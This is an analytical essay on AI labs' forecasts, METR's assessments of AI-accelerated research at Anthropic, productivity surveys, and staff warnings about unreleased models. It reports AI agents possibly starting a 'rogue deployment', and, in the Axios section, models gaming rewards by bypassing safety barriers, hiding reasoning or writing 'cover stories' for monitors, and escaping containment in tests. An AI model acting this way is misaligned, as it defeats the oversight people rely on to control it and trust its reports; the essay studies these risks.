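| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Met in programming at some companies | Agents do much of the work at leading labs |
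| Demis Hassabis, January 2025: his company and a team of mathematicians close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within 18 months | Not met | OpenAI solved one two months after the deadline |
| Amodei, March 2025: Anthropic's models may reach its third safety level in 2025 | Anthropic applied that level's protections in May 2025 | Long since passed |
| Anthropic, March 2025: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due | Not met in full |
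| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant "plausible" by September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met | Same |
| OpenAI, November 2025: "very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | Far exceeded | AI has solved major open problems in mathematics |

Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has pushed back his predicted date for AI smarter than any human by about a year each year. In January 2026 he said it might arrive by the end of 2026, or in 2027 at the latest. Hassabis was more cautious about AGI, saying in March 2025 that he expected it in five to ten years. His forecast can be proved wrong before 2030 only if AGI arrives sooner.

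A single agent that noticeably changed the output of one or two companies would have fulfilled Altman's forecast about agents. Anthropic's engineers were already merging more code in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 agents there were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was also closing more sales per salesperson and processing more contracts. But Anthropic is far from a typical employer, so its experience is poor evidence that agents have joined the workforce in general.

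The research intern looks like a clear success, but OpenAI both set the goal and judged the result. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) quotes the company's description of a system that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. When Altman announced the goal eleven months earlier, he spoke only of an "intern-level" assistant, which is a loose standard because interns' abilities vary. The claim is plausible, because a competitor was reporting something similar at the time. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version of itself* (Huamani, 2026) reports that by August Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a high-level prompt, with people supervising.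 Altman had also called the intern, and the full AI researcher that OpenAI wants by March 2028, the "core thrust" of its research programme, so the company could put more people and computing power into making its forecast come true.

On the same evening as his remark about code, Amodei said that Anthropic might reach its third safety level that year. This remark has attracted far less attention. The level is for models that could let an unskilled person do work towards a biological or similar weapon that would otherwise take something like a PhD in virology. He said that the latest model was not there yet but was "getting there". Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the level's protections because it could no longer rule out that they were needed. The AI Digest's survey showed that outsiders were less alert to this danger.

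### Will powerful AI arrive on time?

Anthropic's most important forecast can soon be checked. In March 2025 the company told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields, able to do almost anything a person can do on a computer and to work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Amodei was less definite at a think tank the same month. He said, with 70 or 80% confidence, that such systems would come in two, three or "maybe four years", which means by March 2029 at the latest.

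Part of the forecast has come true. A system that solves the Navier–Stokes problem is doing work that a top mathematician would be proud of, and agents now work alone for hours or days. But people still direct most of the research at Anthropic. The share that Claude leads rose from nothing in February 2026 to 26% in August. At that rate it would reach only about half by February 2027, though it could rise faster. In early November Anthropic expected to reach its safety policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress imminently. Eight days later it said it had reached the threshold, though both statements were based on what it expected from future models. It also said it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight.

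Anthropic will probably miss the early 2027 date if the definition is taken seriously, but may well meet the 2029 one. The sceptics' forecasts may prove too late. Redwood Research's post, which was right about the 90% figure, gave a median of about the start of 2032 for AI fully automating research engineering at the leading company. The AI Futures Project now expects something at least as impressive in 2027.

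### Forecasts that were too cautious

OpenAI made the clearest mistake in the other direction. In *AI progress and recommendations* (6 November 2025), it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Ten months later, an OpenAI model solved Navier–Stokes. The 2028 forecast was not as bad as it looks, because the date by which someone is pretty confident of an event is naturally later than the date they think most likely. That doesn't excuse the 2026 forecast, which was too low.

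OpenAI was in a better position than almost anyone to make this forecast accurately. It had the unreleased models, had seen them earn gold-medal scores at the mathematical olympiad that summer, and said that its forecast reflected its research progress. It still underestimated AI in mathematics, as did forecasters outside the labs, so inside knowledge did not help much.

Anthropic's financial forecasts have also been too low. In November 2025, news reports put its projected 2028 revenue at up to $70 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion for the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of $68 billion, so the company had almost reached its 2028 projection two years early.

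Lab leaders are often said to be right about the direction and too early on the dates. This is true of Amodei on code and Hassabis on mathematics, and of Musk on a generous reading of the direction, but not of OpenAI on discoveries or Anthropic on revenue. Nor were the leaders simply better at predicting technical progress than economic use, because other businesses adopted AI coding more slowly than Amodei's words implied, while customers spent far more than his company projected. Like the case reports, eight famous forecasts can't show how often leaders are right.

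### Marketing or vindication?

Many critics regard lab leaders' forecasts as marketing. A company that needs money benefits when investors believe its product will soon do everything, and it loses little if the predicted date passes. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and can keep those promises only if it grows enormously. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz describes its core business plan as getting AI to build better AI (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). Warnings can also help to sell shares. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic was calling for an industry-wide pause, and warning that AI might soon improve itself, just as the company prepared to list at a valuation of almost $1 trillion.

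Fundraising doesn't fully explain the forecasts, though. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it didn't urgently need cash. If it wanted every number to impress investors, it would have projected more revenue for 2028 than the $70 billion it did. The likely explanation is that investors punish a company for missing a revenue target but rarely for missing a date for powerful AI, so leaders can be bolder about AI dates than about revenue.

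Modest forecasts also sometimes serve lab leaders' interests. OpenAI's post about small discoveries predicted that daily life would feel "surprisingly constant", and argued that most developers should face minimal additional regulation. A reader who believed the prediction would find the argument more reasonable. The post also called the risks of superintelligent AI potentially catastrophic, so it did not only reassure. Still, anyone who discounts every bold forecast as a sales pitch has reason to be suspicious of modest forecasts that serve a lab's interests.

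There is also a good case that events have vindicated the leaders. When Amodei and his future co-founders began measuring how models improve with scale, a model cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train and could barely write a coherent paragraph. They predicted that the trend would continue up to models costing billions, which many people inside and outside OpenAI doubted. Amodei's forecast about code looked foolish in September 2025, but a year later it was true of his own company. People who ignored him because he had missed a deadline would have been badly unprepared.

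Selection makes this record less impressive than it seems. People who doubted in 2020 that bigger models would keep improving did not found companies to train them. If the trend had stopped, the believers' companies would have failed and nobody would ask them for forecasts. The successes are also not independent, because most of them follow from one prediction, that the trend would continue. Amodei's group deserves credit for making that prediction when it was unpopular. But they would predict the same for next year whether or not progress was about to slow, so their confidence gives little warning of a slowdown.

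Better information explains some of the successes, most plausibly the forecast about the third safety level, because Amodei knew how close the last model had come. It doesn't explain the forecast about code well. Amodei was wrong by about a year, even though a chief executive should be especially good at predicting his own company's code six months ahead. He may not have known the current figure, in which case his access to the data would have helped him little. In September 2025 he said that Claude was writing "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code, and Redwood Research thinks he had only a vague sense of the number.

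All these forecasts are worded too vaguely to be proved wrong. "May" and "plausible" express doubt honestly, but they don't give a probability that can be checked against the outcome. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that progress had gone about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have predicted the specific direction of code. A two-year error is small over a decade, but it widens a forecast of two to four years to anywhere from zero to six.

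The marketing theory explains how leaders describe their old forecasts better than it explains why they made them. Amodei had been right about scaling, his original forecast sounded sincere, and he hedged the bolder half of it. Seven months later he had an obvious interest in calling it "absolutely true", and he did, though it was at best true on some teams. This troubled Redwood Research more than the forecast did, because Anthropic's plan for reducing catastrophic risk depends partly on people trusting what the company says about its models. Redwood suggests believing Anthropic's precise written claims, such as those in its system cards, and putting much less trust in its chief executive's off-the-cuff ones, advice that is sensible for the other labs too.

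Redwood Research also praised Amodei for making short-term forecasts at all, and asked Anthropic to publish the share of AI-written code with a clear definition. Anthropic has since done so, and has made new forecasts that are easier to check than the old ones. It wrote in June 2026 that AI could become able that year to do software tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. It relied on a trend in which the length of tasks AI can do doubles about every four months. Starting from 12 hours in March 2026, that gives about 57 hours, or seven working days, in December. It is hard to establish whether models have reached that length, because METR's tests could not reliably measure much beyond 16 hours when it tried them on Claude Mythos Preview.

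## What outside assessors found when given access to unreleased models

Labs choose which internal results to publish, so outsiders can check a lab's account of its progress only if the lab gives them access. METR got access twice in 2026, first at four companies and then at Anthropic alone. It found that Anthropic was progressing faster than most outsiders had thought, and that the company's own researchers weren't sure how to interpret their data.

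### A month at four companies

METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR tested the most capable internal models that the companies shared, wrote a private report for each company, and agreed with each one which non-public facts it could publish. It then published a single report on all four. The companies had no right to approve that report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response.

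METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running on their own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it very robust, and it expected this to change substantially within months. Someone with access only to public models could not have been confident of either judgement, because both depend on what the internal models can do and how staff use them. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR calls the pilot the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development, which may well be true, though few others have attempted one.

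The pilot is less useful for estimating the size of the gap between internal and public models. METR's summary gives no figure for it, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities, so readers can't tell which of the four had the strongest unreleased model.

Any company could have left the pilot without the public knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its information. METR allowed this partly to keep good relations with the companies. The four named companies stayed to the end, but outsiders can't tell whether any others joined and left. A company that disliked what METR was finding would have had the most reason to leave, so the published results could make the industry look better than it is.

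The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it accepts was a subjective call, so some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main conclusions. One reader of the summary replied that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which is true as long as access is voluntary. What METR published deserves a fair amount of trust because the companies could not veto its conclusions, but the absence of a criticism does not mean there was nothing to criticise.

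Even with these limits, the pilot went much further than an ordinary outside test. In its pre-release check of Claude Mythos 5.1, by contrast, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one staff member. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text.

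### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its second and deeper look inside a lab, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR examined how much faster the company is improving its models and how much of the change is due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

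METR had the unreleased models' scores and the date on which each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. The dates let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models itself nor was given the chance. So METR knew far more than the public about how good the internal models were, but it had to take Anthropic's measurements largely on trust.

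Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR called the estimate highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The public part of the evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, a year would bring about 23 months of progress at the old pace.

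| Analysis | New pace ÷ old pace | A year's progress, in months at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 18–34 |
| Other choices of method | 1.1–2.9 | 13–35 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic makes as much progress in about 16 days as it used to make in a month. Someone who planned in October 2025 for a year of progress at the old pace would have been nearly a year behind by October 2026.

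The confidence interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it accounts for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models. When METR tried different assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The strongest models are also difficult to score because the benchmarks are running out of hard questions.

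The drop to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models is the best reason to doubt the main figure. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would make its recent gains look bigger than they were. Another explanation METR offers is that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, so the speed-up may be as large as it looks. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the speed-up. Still, every version of the analysis showed some acceleration, and METR had evidence besides the index.

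AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits that the finding is limited to well-specified tasks, and METR is uncertain how far it applies to messier work. A model can become twice as good at solving problems with checkable answers without improving as much at choosing which problems to work on.

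### What the unreleased models added

The scores of the unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could argue this. Adding the newest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, which Anthropic had given in an earlier system card, to about 1.9.

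Public data show some acceleration. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, on top of a one-off jump when they arrived. But that analysis covers the whole industry since 2023 and points to a new kind of model as the cause, so it could not show whether AI was now speeding up the research itself.

Many informed outsiders had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. Lifland and colleagues, whose model had given METR's finding a low probability, estimated that the part of the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had thought too aggressive.

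Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and found it odd that others were, because people inside the labs had been saying for months that their private information was alarming. He has a point, since outsiders who dismissed those warnings as hype ignored useful information. But the warnings were vague, and the labs had often been wrong about dates in their forecasts, so a reader in early 2026 had no good way to turn a claim like "progress is speeding up" into a number.

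### Anthropic's researchers are also unsure

METR was much less confident about what caused the acceleration. It was sure that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. In late 2025, factors other than AI probably mattered a lot, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

If the pace has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, assuming the causes add. If they multiply, the figure is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues use. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 80%, which is a subjective judgement.

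According to Brinsa, one researcher said in an interview that programming a single idea could once take up to two days, so staff never ran some experiments. The researcher said that with AI they test many more. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though some researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

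METR wrote in its opening note that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about how to put it together. Even Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's safety policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much."

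These people had access to the models and training records and could ask each other questions, but they couldn't separate the effects of causes that had all changed at once. Anthropic had hired more researchers, improved its methods and given its staff better AI during the same months, and it can't rerun the year without one of those changes.

If hiring caused most of the acceleration, it should fade when hiring slows, but if AI caused it, better models should increase it further. An insider who can't tell which happened can say how good the newest model is, but is much less able to predict how good next year's will be.

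### The evidence that Anthropic removed

The public saw less evidence than METR did, because Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could disclose that a redaction existed and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material. The material it saw but could not describe included important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

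The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR puts it. Most METR staff also have to rely on the judgement of colleagues who worked on the project, including Ajeya Cotra, who was not on it and did not see the unredacted text. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic removed METR's reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most important conclusion, and it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

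Anthropic also cancelled METR's planned check of how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. It did so midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so for now the public has only Anthropic's own account of the split. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had listed the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to track, and had proposed that outside evaluators monitor the figures.

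METR has its own conflicts of interest. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also admits that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

On balance, METR's main conclusion is believable. METR controlled its own methods and wording, took no money, and reached a result that most of its staff had not expected. An evaluator trying to please Anthropic would probably not have suggested that the company was close to, or past, one of its own danger thresholds. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and a finding that its research had doubled in pace could have helped the share price. The redactions may have been commercially justified and still have left the public with the half of the evidence that was easiest to dispute.

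On 15 October, while METR was finishing its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states the aim of closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. That aim is worthwhile, and METR's assessment went some way towards it, but closing that gap does little to bring the public's understanding closer to that of either group.

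### Two risk reports

METR has also reviewed the sections on automated research in Anthropic's February and August 2026 risk reports. Anthropic uses these reports to argue that its models are or aren't dangerous in particular ways, and the sections METR reviewed cover how much the models contribute to research.

The February report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence was inadequate. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about what the model could do. METR thought the survey showed very little because it was small and poorly worded, and its answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

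A bigger problem was that Anthropic's argument covered the danger of AI taking over research completely but left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. By October, METR thought this speedup was probably happening at Anthropic.

METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had only had the February report. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field. Anthropic was right, but its readers had no good way of knowing that. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of the support was not public, including the company's internal research tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

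In its April system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that even with AI it was "well short of" a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Its public August report said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which Brinsa describes as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

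Readers of the public version would have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.5, or perhaps 1.7. Nobody can measure research progress to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 does not show that the true figure is below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of progress due to AI. Cotra reports that in early November the company told investors it "may imminently meet" this threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

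The February report suffered from poor analysis, which outside reviewers could help to fix. In August, Anthropic's staff had understood the situation fairly well and written down their doubts, but the company published a firmer statement than its evidence supported. More research into how models work would not have helped with this overstatement.

### How well people judge their own speed

Staff surveys often appear in these arguments, including in Anthropic's system cards, so it matters whether people can tell how much AI speeds them up. The best-known test suggests they can be badly wrong.

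In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source software projects. The developers picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Beforehand, they expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, but it made tasks take 19% longer. Afterwards, they still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. METR also asked experts in economics and machine learning for predictions, and they were further off, expecting time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

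The trial was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The developers also knew their projects extremely well, which left less for AI to contribute, and some had little practice with the tools. The 19% estimate is therefore weak evidence of how AI affects staff at Anthropic in 2026. But the trial does show that people can be wrong about whether AI is speeding up or slowing down their work, even while they are doing it.

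METR (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. It reported in February that developers were probably faster with AI than they had been a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. The raw results showed a speed-up of 18% for developers returning from the original trial and 4% for new recruits. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part, and it could not time people reliably when they ran several agents at once. Developers who got the most out of AI were also the least willing to do tasks without it, so the results probably understate the benefit. Their reluctance suggests that they find AI useful, but the first trial showed that developers can misjudge whether it speeds them up.

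Most of the newer evidence comes from asking people, as controlled trials are becoming impractical. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much more value they produced because of AI around March 2026. The survey was more detailed than Anthropic's surveys had been.

| Who answered | Reported gain from AI |
|---|---|
| Engineers and researchers in METR's survey, 2026 | around 2 times |
| 130 research staff at Anthropic, March 2026 | 4 times (median) |
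| Anthropic staff in informal polls, October 2026 | about 12 times (average) |

The first figure is from Kwa (2026), a METR researcher. The last comes from Slack polls in which people voted with emojis, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Numbers like these had also drawn scepticism before the October polls. In a LessWrong thread started by wunan, people discussed an Anthropic system card in which heavy users of AI reported a median gain of 2x and a mean above 3x. One participant disbelieved these gains because of METR's trial.

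Kwa tried to get round self-reports by working from what Anthropic's staff produce. He starts from the company's figure of eight times as much merged code per person, and uses a standard formula from economics for output that needs two kinds of work:

U = M^β

U is how many times more productive researchers become, M is how many times more code they produce, and β is the share of their time they spent on coding before AI. If M is 8 and β is one half, U is √8, or about 2.8. The gain is much smaller than eightfold because the other half of the job is no faster.

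AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.8 times as long for the same work, the real increase is about 4.4 times and U falls to about two. Kwa settles on roughly 2.5 for coding agents alone, but stresses that this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

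More productive researchers still have to wait for experiments to run, so the company as a whole speeds up less than they do. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Greenblatt: if researchers become U times as productive and computing power stays the same, overall research becomes U^0.55 times as fast. By that rule, researchers who are 2.8 times as productive make research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling its speed would require them to be 3.5 times as productive. If Anthropic's staff were 12 times as productive in October, research would have run at 3.9 times its old pace, about twice METR's estimate. By this calculation, the staff overestimated their productivity gain.

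Cotra reaches the opposite view. Models improve through more training compute and better methods, so if compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, and the compute for experiments hasn't grown faster either, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour (2²), and tripling it takes nine times (3²). Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to sustain the new pace. Cotra estimates a gain of about 10 times, close to the 12 times that staff reported.

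So the same poll results can look far too high or about right, depending on which reasonable assumptions are used. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and its agreement with a count of emojis does little to confirm it. The surveys do support the weaker claim that AI's help increased. Staff reported larger gains in October than in March, and METR's data on the models suggest that something had sped up. People may be better at noticing an increase in AI's help than at estimating its size, although nobody has tested this at a lab.

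### How far ahead the unreleased models are

The best-documented case of the gap between insiders and the public is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff used from late February 2026, six weeks before the public heard about it. Outsiders could not use a model of that class until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it had done by June. The gap lasted six weeks if it ended when people knew what the model could do, or a little over three months if it ended when they could use one like it.

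The best public Claude model at the end of February was Opus 4.6, which METR estimated could complete software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, as Understanding AI reports. On Mythos Preview, METR's tests ran into their ceiling at about 16 hours. If the true figure was at least 16, and the length of tasks was doubling every four months as Anthropic believes, the model was at least

4 × log₂(16/12) ≈ 1.7 months

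ahead of anything Anthropic had released. The real lead was probably longer, since the tests could not measure how far past 16 hours the model went.

The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 look like a more up-to-date measure. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem when nobody outside the labs had done it with a public model. That may be because the labs' private models are far stronger, but a lab can also use far more computing power on a problem. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much computing power on their AIs as members of the public do. If a released model has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, a customer who tries once will almost certainly fail, while a lab that tries 10,000 times with the same model has a 63% chance of at least one success.

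A proof shows what a company can do with its best model and a very large budget, but not how much each contributed. It also shows that outsiders should be cautious about relying on their own experience. Someone who has used a public model every day for months and never seen it do original mathematics has learned little about what the lab that made it can achieve.

Going by the dates, a reasonable guess is that in late 2026 the best internal models are one to four months ahead of the best public ones. At Anthropic's present pace, which is twice the old one, that lead would equal two to eight months of progress at the old pace. This estimate rests mainly on one model at one company. It may be too low for OpenAI, because the internal research model in the Hugging Face attack was never meant for release and the public may never see what it could do. Anthropic's lead may be smaller than this in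 the winter, because the company has delayed pretraining its next model until January.

GPT-4 was released in 2023, about seven months after its training ended in 2022. The public's wait for a Mythos-class model was roughly half as long, but models were improving nearly twice as fast, so the capability gap between public and unreleased models may have been about the same.

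## Staff warnings about unreleased models

Hardly anyone outside a lab gets the access that METR had. Others learn about a lab's unreleased models from its announcements or from staff who decide to talk. Staff can warn of a danger months before the company publishes its test results, but they usually can't show the evidence.

### The Axios report

On 24 November 2026, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than any they have released, and that many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. They also said that the models had been difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

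The sources blamed two developments. Reinforcement learning makes models better at gaming their rewards, which can include bypassing safety barriers when that earns a higher score. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, and some reportedly hide it altogether or write a "cover story" for the monitors.

Staff disagree about what to do. Some think the problems can be fixed. One proposal is to keep future frontier models inside the companies and let outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. Others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had become out of touch with how severe the risks are, and staff with direct knowledge of the issue feared executives would choose profits over safety.

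In their replies, neither company disputed that this debate was happening. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It cited its delay of pretraining, and it rejected the idea that keeping a model internal makes it safe.

Public evidence supports parts of the report. Unreleased models produced the autumn's mathematical proofs, one such model took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and both companies had already reported that their newer models were harder to monitor. The claim about what employees believe is much harder to check, because "many" could mean 30 people or 3,000. Some of the sources work outside the two companies, and Axios does not say how many of them had used the models.

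Axios also doesn't identify the models that staff consider too dangerous to release, or describe the tests. A model that escapes from an isolated environment once in 10,000 attempts and one that escapes half the time are both difficult to contain, but a company should respond to them very differently. The headline goes further than the reporting by describing the models as too powerful "to ever release", while some of the sources expect a solution.

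The Hugging Face case gives some support to the complaint about executives, because the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the agents' message board. In public, though, lab leaders express much the same worries as their staff. Altman called his chief scientist's proposal for limits on AI development the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. The complaint may therefore be more about priorities than knowledge, since an executive can know how bad the test results are and still decide to release the model.

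### Earlier warnings and what came of them

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several passable paragraphs, and withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. This was the company's own decision rather than a protest by its staff, and OpenAI admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released larger versions over the following months. In August two researchers from Brown University published a replica of the full model, and in November OpenAI released the original, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was a false alarm, although machine-written spam became a problem with later models.

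In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and he returned within days. Reuters then reported, citing two people, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), which could reportedly solve mathematics problems at a schoolchild's level. Reuters had not seen the letter, and another person familiar with the matter told journalists that the board never received one.

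The board said it dismissed Altman because it could not trust him to be candid. Lawfare notes that the safety-focused board members ended up losing their seats instead. According to later news reports, Q* developed into the work behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. If those reports are right, the researchers had spotted something important, because reasoning models account for much of the progress since. But o1 did not threaten humanity, and the public has never seen the researchers' predictions, if they made any definite ones.

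In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter known as "A Right to Warn". They argued that labs hold much non-public information about risks, and that confidentiality agreements stop the people who know it from speaking. They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risk, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. The letter did not concern a particular model. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, covered it alongside a dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which forbade departing staff to criticise the company.

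OpenAI had already begun releasing former staff from those agreements a few weeks earlier, after press coverage. The letter's other requests took longer, and some were later included in whistleblower legislation. At the time, even sympathetic readers wanted more detail. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the argument about AI safety had begun to feel "a bit tedious", since the harms from language models had so far been more funny than terrifying. That was a fair description of 2024, though it did not predict 2026 well.

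By July 2026, many more staff were giving warnings. Some 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Kaplan of Anthropic, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They saw a real risk that automated research would speed up AI development beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. One signatory, Stephanie Chan, wrote that after a decade in AI the pace of progress still surprised her every few months, however often she updated her predictions. This is good evidence that insiders worry about where AI development is heading, but the signatories did not claim that any particular model was too dangerous to release.

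Two months later Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026) explains in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though not fake, given the pressure on the people doing it, who carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

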